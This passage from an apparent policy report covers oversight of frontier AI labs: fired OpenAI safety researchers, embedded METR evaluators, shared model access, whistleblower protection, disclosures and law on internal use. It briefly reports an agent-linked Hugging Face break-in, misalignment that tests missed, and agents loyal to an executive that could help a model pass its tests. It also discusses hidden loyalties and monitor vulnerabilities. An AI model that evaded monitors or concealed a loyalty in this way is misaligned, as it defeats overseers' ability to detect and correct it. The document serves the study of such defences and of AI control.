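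Several employees known for their concern about safety left over the following months. Kokotajlo gave up equity so he could criticise the company. People who resign can warn the public, but they can no longer notice new problems from inside the company.

Staff pressure had more effect in 2026. In July, employees of several major developers, including OpenAI's Jasmine Wang, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. After METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei then endorsed the idea of pacing research.

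By November, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought the companies should stop training new models, according to an Axios investigation summarised by Business Today. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Some employees feared that executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety. OpenAI said it had added safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had postponed part of a recent model's training to strengthen security. Neither company attributed these changes to staff pressure.

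These employees objected to risks that many colleagues already knew about. Nobody had to expose a secret plot, so the episodes are little evidence of how likely an insider is to expose one, though they do show how concern spreads through a large staff. At a lab with 100 insiders, the other employees might not know enough about the newest model to worry.

Employees would also have less leverage, because a strike by researchers would barely interrupt a lab that runs on agents. Stix and colleagues point out that a company could train its agents not to strike.

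### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had co-written *AI Behind Closed Doors* while at Apollo Research. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

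OpenAI suspected three employees of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent him disappearing messages on Signal. A week later, the company called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them, The Wall Street Journal reported.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach went beyond what they had described in a public letter. OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and declined to argue about the details in public. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the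 dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, says OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

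Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been promoting a proposal that companies should not build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he removed the company's secrets from the proposal and had permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters.

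Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether its account or the researchers' is right. If OpenAI is right, its staff's work with evaluators became a route for leaks, and other labs will want to restrict such contact. If the researchers are right, the company used its secrecy rules to get rid of critics. Monitoring that would detect a spy sending secrets over Signal would also detect an employee warning an outside expert.

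The dismissals may have silenced others too. In their letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's handling of the matter had discouraged open disagreement about safety, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but at least some people have probably become more cautious.

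### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR this kind of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Their access includes company computers, office space and most of the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and its model architectures, which it thinks are especially likely to leak.

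Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators. The lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Anthropic can make it remove information in categories defined in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified.

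Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through METR's assessment of the company's pace.

OpenAI has so far given evaluators shorter visits. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face break-in. The Journal reported that the terms caused friction inside the company, with Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanting to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from the visitors and Korbak worrying that METR would see too little.

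Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. But on 22 October OpenAI announced the results of a pilot with METR and Redwood. One person from each organisation had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. According to METR, they found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found similar problems at Anthropic in March. So even in a few weeks, outside evaluators can find weaknesses that a lab's own staff have missed.

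Evaluators also add very little to the risk of theft. Suppose a lab with 20 insiders brings in six evaluators, and each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance of at least one compromised person rises from 10 to 12 per cent. Evaluators who don't know the model's architecture also have less to leak than the other insiders. If the evaluators as a team have a 50 per cent chance of finding and reporting serious wrongdoing, the chance that nobody reports it falls from 67 to 33 per cent.

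An attacker could target the evaluators' own organisation instead. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. This risk is lower if evaluators work on the lab's own computers and keep their notes there.

Excluding architectures protects some of a lab's most valuable insights. But Balesni and his colleagues were worried about new architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and an evaluator who can't see the architecture may not find out about such a change until the model exists.

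METR's agreement also covers AI risks, incidents and safety practices, which is not quite the same as supervising the people in charge. To catch an executive misusing a model, evaluators would need to see what the executive had asked it to do. The lab would have to log those requests in a system the executive couldn't edit or switch off.

### Sharing access among institutions

Forethought recommends that labs share their models' capabilities with several independent institutions so that no small group has a monopoly on them. For example, if a company's executives could use a model to find security holes in military software, the people defending that software should have an equally good model.

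The added risk of theft depends on what the lab shares. If three institutions instead of one held a copy of the weights, with 100 insiders each, the chance of at least one compromised insider would rise from 39 to 78 per cent. If the other two used the model only through an interface, their staff could misuse it or train another model on its answers, but they couldn't copy the weights.

Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project goes much further, suggesting that labs give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally, to look for signs of misalignment. He estimates that this and his other proposals would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking a lab's work. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner. Access on that scale would make it very hard to hide what a model can do, but it would be unsuitable for a version without safeguards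 against its use for hacking or designing weapons.

Institutions could also share control without sharing secrets. For example, a lab might need an outside body's approval before turning off the monitoring of its agents. That body would need to know the lab's reason, but not the weights or the training method. This would restrain a dishonest executive while adding almost no one who could leak a design.

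### Looking for hidden loyalties

To find a hidden loyalty, an auditor would have to examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. These audits therefore give more people very deep access, and a lab might have to choose between an auditor who sees too little to find the problem and one who sees enough to leak the entire training method.

Even with full access, auditors might miss problems. Standard tests missed the misalignment in Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, and a hidden loyalty could be at least as hard to detect. Forethought warns that outside auditors may have weaker AI tools than the lab they inspect. Checks by the final buyer may also come too late, because if a lab's internal agents are already loyal to its chief executive, they can help the version sold to the military pass its tests.

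A lab could test its auditors by planting a secret loyalty in a test model and seeing whether they find it. Passing would show that they can find loyalties like the planted one, but an executive with better tools might hide one more carefully.

It may be easier to stop someone from inserting a loyalty into a model in the first place. Forethought wants a lab's security to hold against its own senior executives. If every change to training data or code needs approval from two people in different teams, and nobody can delete the record of changes, a chief executive can't secretly have an AI agent make one. The same rule would make it harder for a spy to sabotage a model, and it doesn't give anyone new access to the designs.

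### Protecting people who report

Protecting whistleblowers makes each insider more likely to speak up without adding insiders. In a group of 20, raising each person's chance of speaking up from 2 to 5 per cent cuts the chance that nobody does from 67 to 36 per cent.

A complaint can itself leak secrets. A researcher who complains that a new training method hides the model's reasoning may have to explain the method. A small office with secure facilities could receive such complaints with little risk, while one posted online could reach every competitor. Kokotajlo would let employees publicly criticise their lab's safety case without the company checking their posts first. That would make criticism harder to suppress, but even a careful author might reveal a detail useful to competitors.

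Whether whistleblowing works also depends on who receives the report. Kokotajlo expects a company that develops AGI in secret to tell the White House, partly so that the president will regard any whistleblower as a traitor. Reporting to a federal agency might then achieve nothing, and an employee would need another option, such as a congressional committee.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. The rules might cover which app to use, which subjects need permission and who can give it. Writing them would take a lab very little effort. The rules would protect employees who follow them and make it easier for a company to show that someone had broken them.

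### What companies could disclose

Pistillo and colleagues want a US standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide what companies must report about the work they hand to agents. Companies could publish some of the information and give the rest confidentially to the government. Their proposed disclosures include:

- how many deliberately planted flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers;
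- how long people take to review and fix a problem after an agent causes it;
- how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without approval;
- which decisions the company reserves for people, and any cases in which an agent made one anyway;
- how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals from agents.

Other industries already use planted flaws. The American airport security agency adds images of fake weapons to its X-ray screens to see whether staff notice, and medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the assessors already know. At an AI lab, planted backdoors would also help show whether reviewers could catch a hidden loyalty.

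Most of these disclosures are totals or lists, so hardly anyone would need new access to produce them. A detailed description of a missed flaw could help an attacker, which is a good reason to give it only to the government. Companies could also report misleading figures, so Pistillo and colleagues want outside assessors to check them. Those assessors would need some access, but a few people could do the checking.

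The proposals mainly address whether people still control the agents, and would reveal less about whether one person controls everyone else. For example, a company could reserve every major decision for humans but let its chief executive make all of them. To cover this, the list of reserved decisions would also have to include how many people must approve each one and whether any of them can refuse without losing their job.

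### What the law requires about internal use

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system on the market or "into service", which can include supplying it for their own use. Stix and colleagues argue that the Act therefore covers a lab that uses a model only internally, but this is their interpretation, not a court's. The Act also exempts research and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, and a lab could claim that its research agents are still part of that development. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send safety reports on their models to the EU's AI Office.

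California's SB 53 explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must describe their safeguards and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from this use. The law also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. But it defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries or property damage, so it might not cover a chief executive who used a model to gain political influence. Many employees who could witness such abuse aren't responsible for managing safety risks, so the law might not protect them either.

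New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to have safety protocols. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies could use the documents both states require to report how much work they hand to agents. Existing laws mostly don't require companies to report this or to let embedded evaluators examine it.

Stix and colleagues cite Illinois House Bill 5116, a 2024 proposal that defined deploying an AI system as using it. That definition was broad enough to include a company's internal use, but a proposed bill imposes no duties.

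American law is stricter about some other products before they go on general sale. A manufacturer that wants to test a new chemical on a small market must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that it won't pose an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also stay within the maximum quantity and number of people exposed that it gave the agency. A similar permit for a frontier model could limit what a lab does with it before release and set a minimum number of people who must approve its most dangerous uses.

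Congress is considering bills that would let the government intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would give such powers to the commerce secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the homeland security secretary. Either could then act against a company whose leaders or agents were out of control. But both secretaries answer to the president, so these powers would offer little protection if the president were working with the company.
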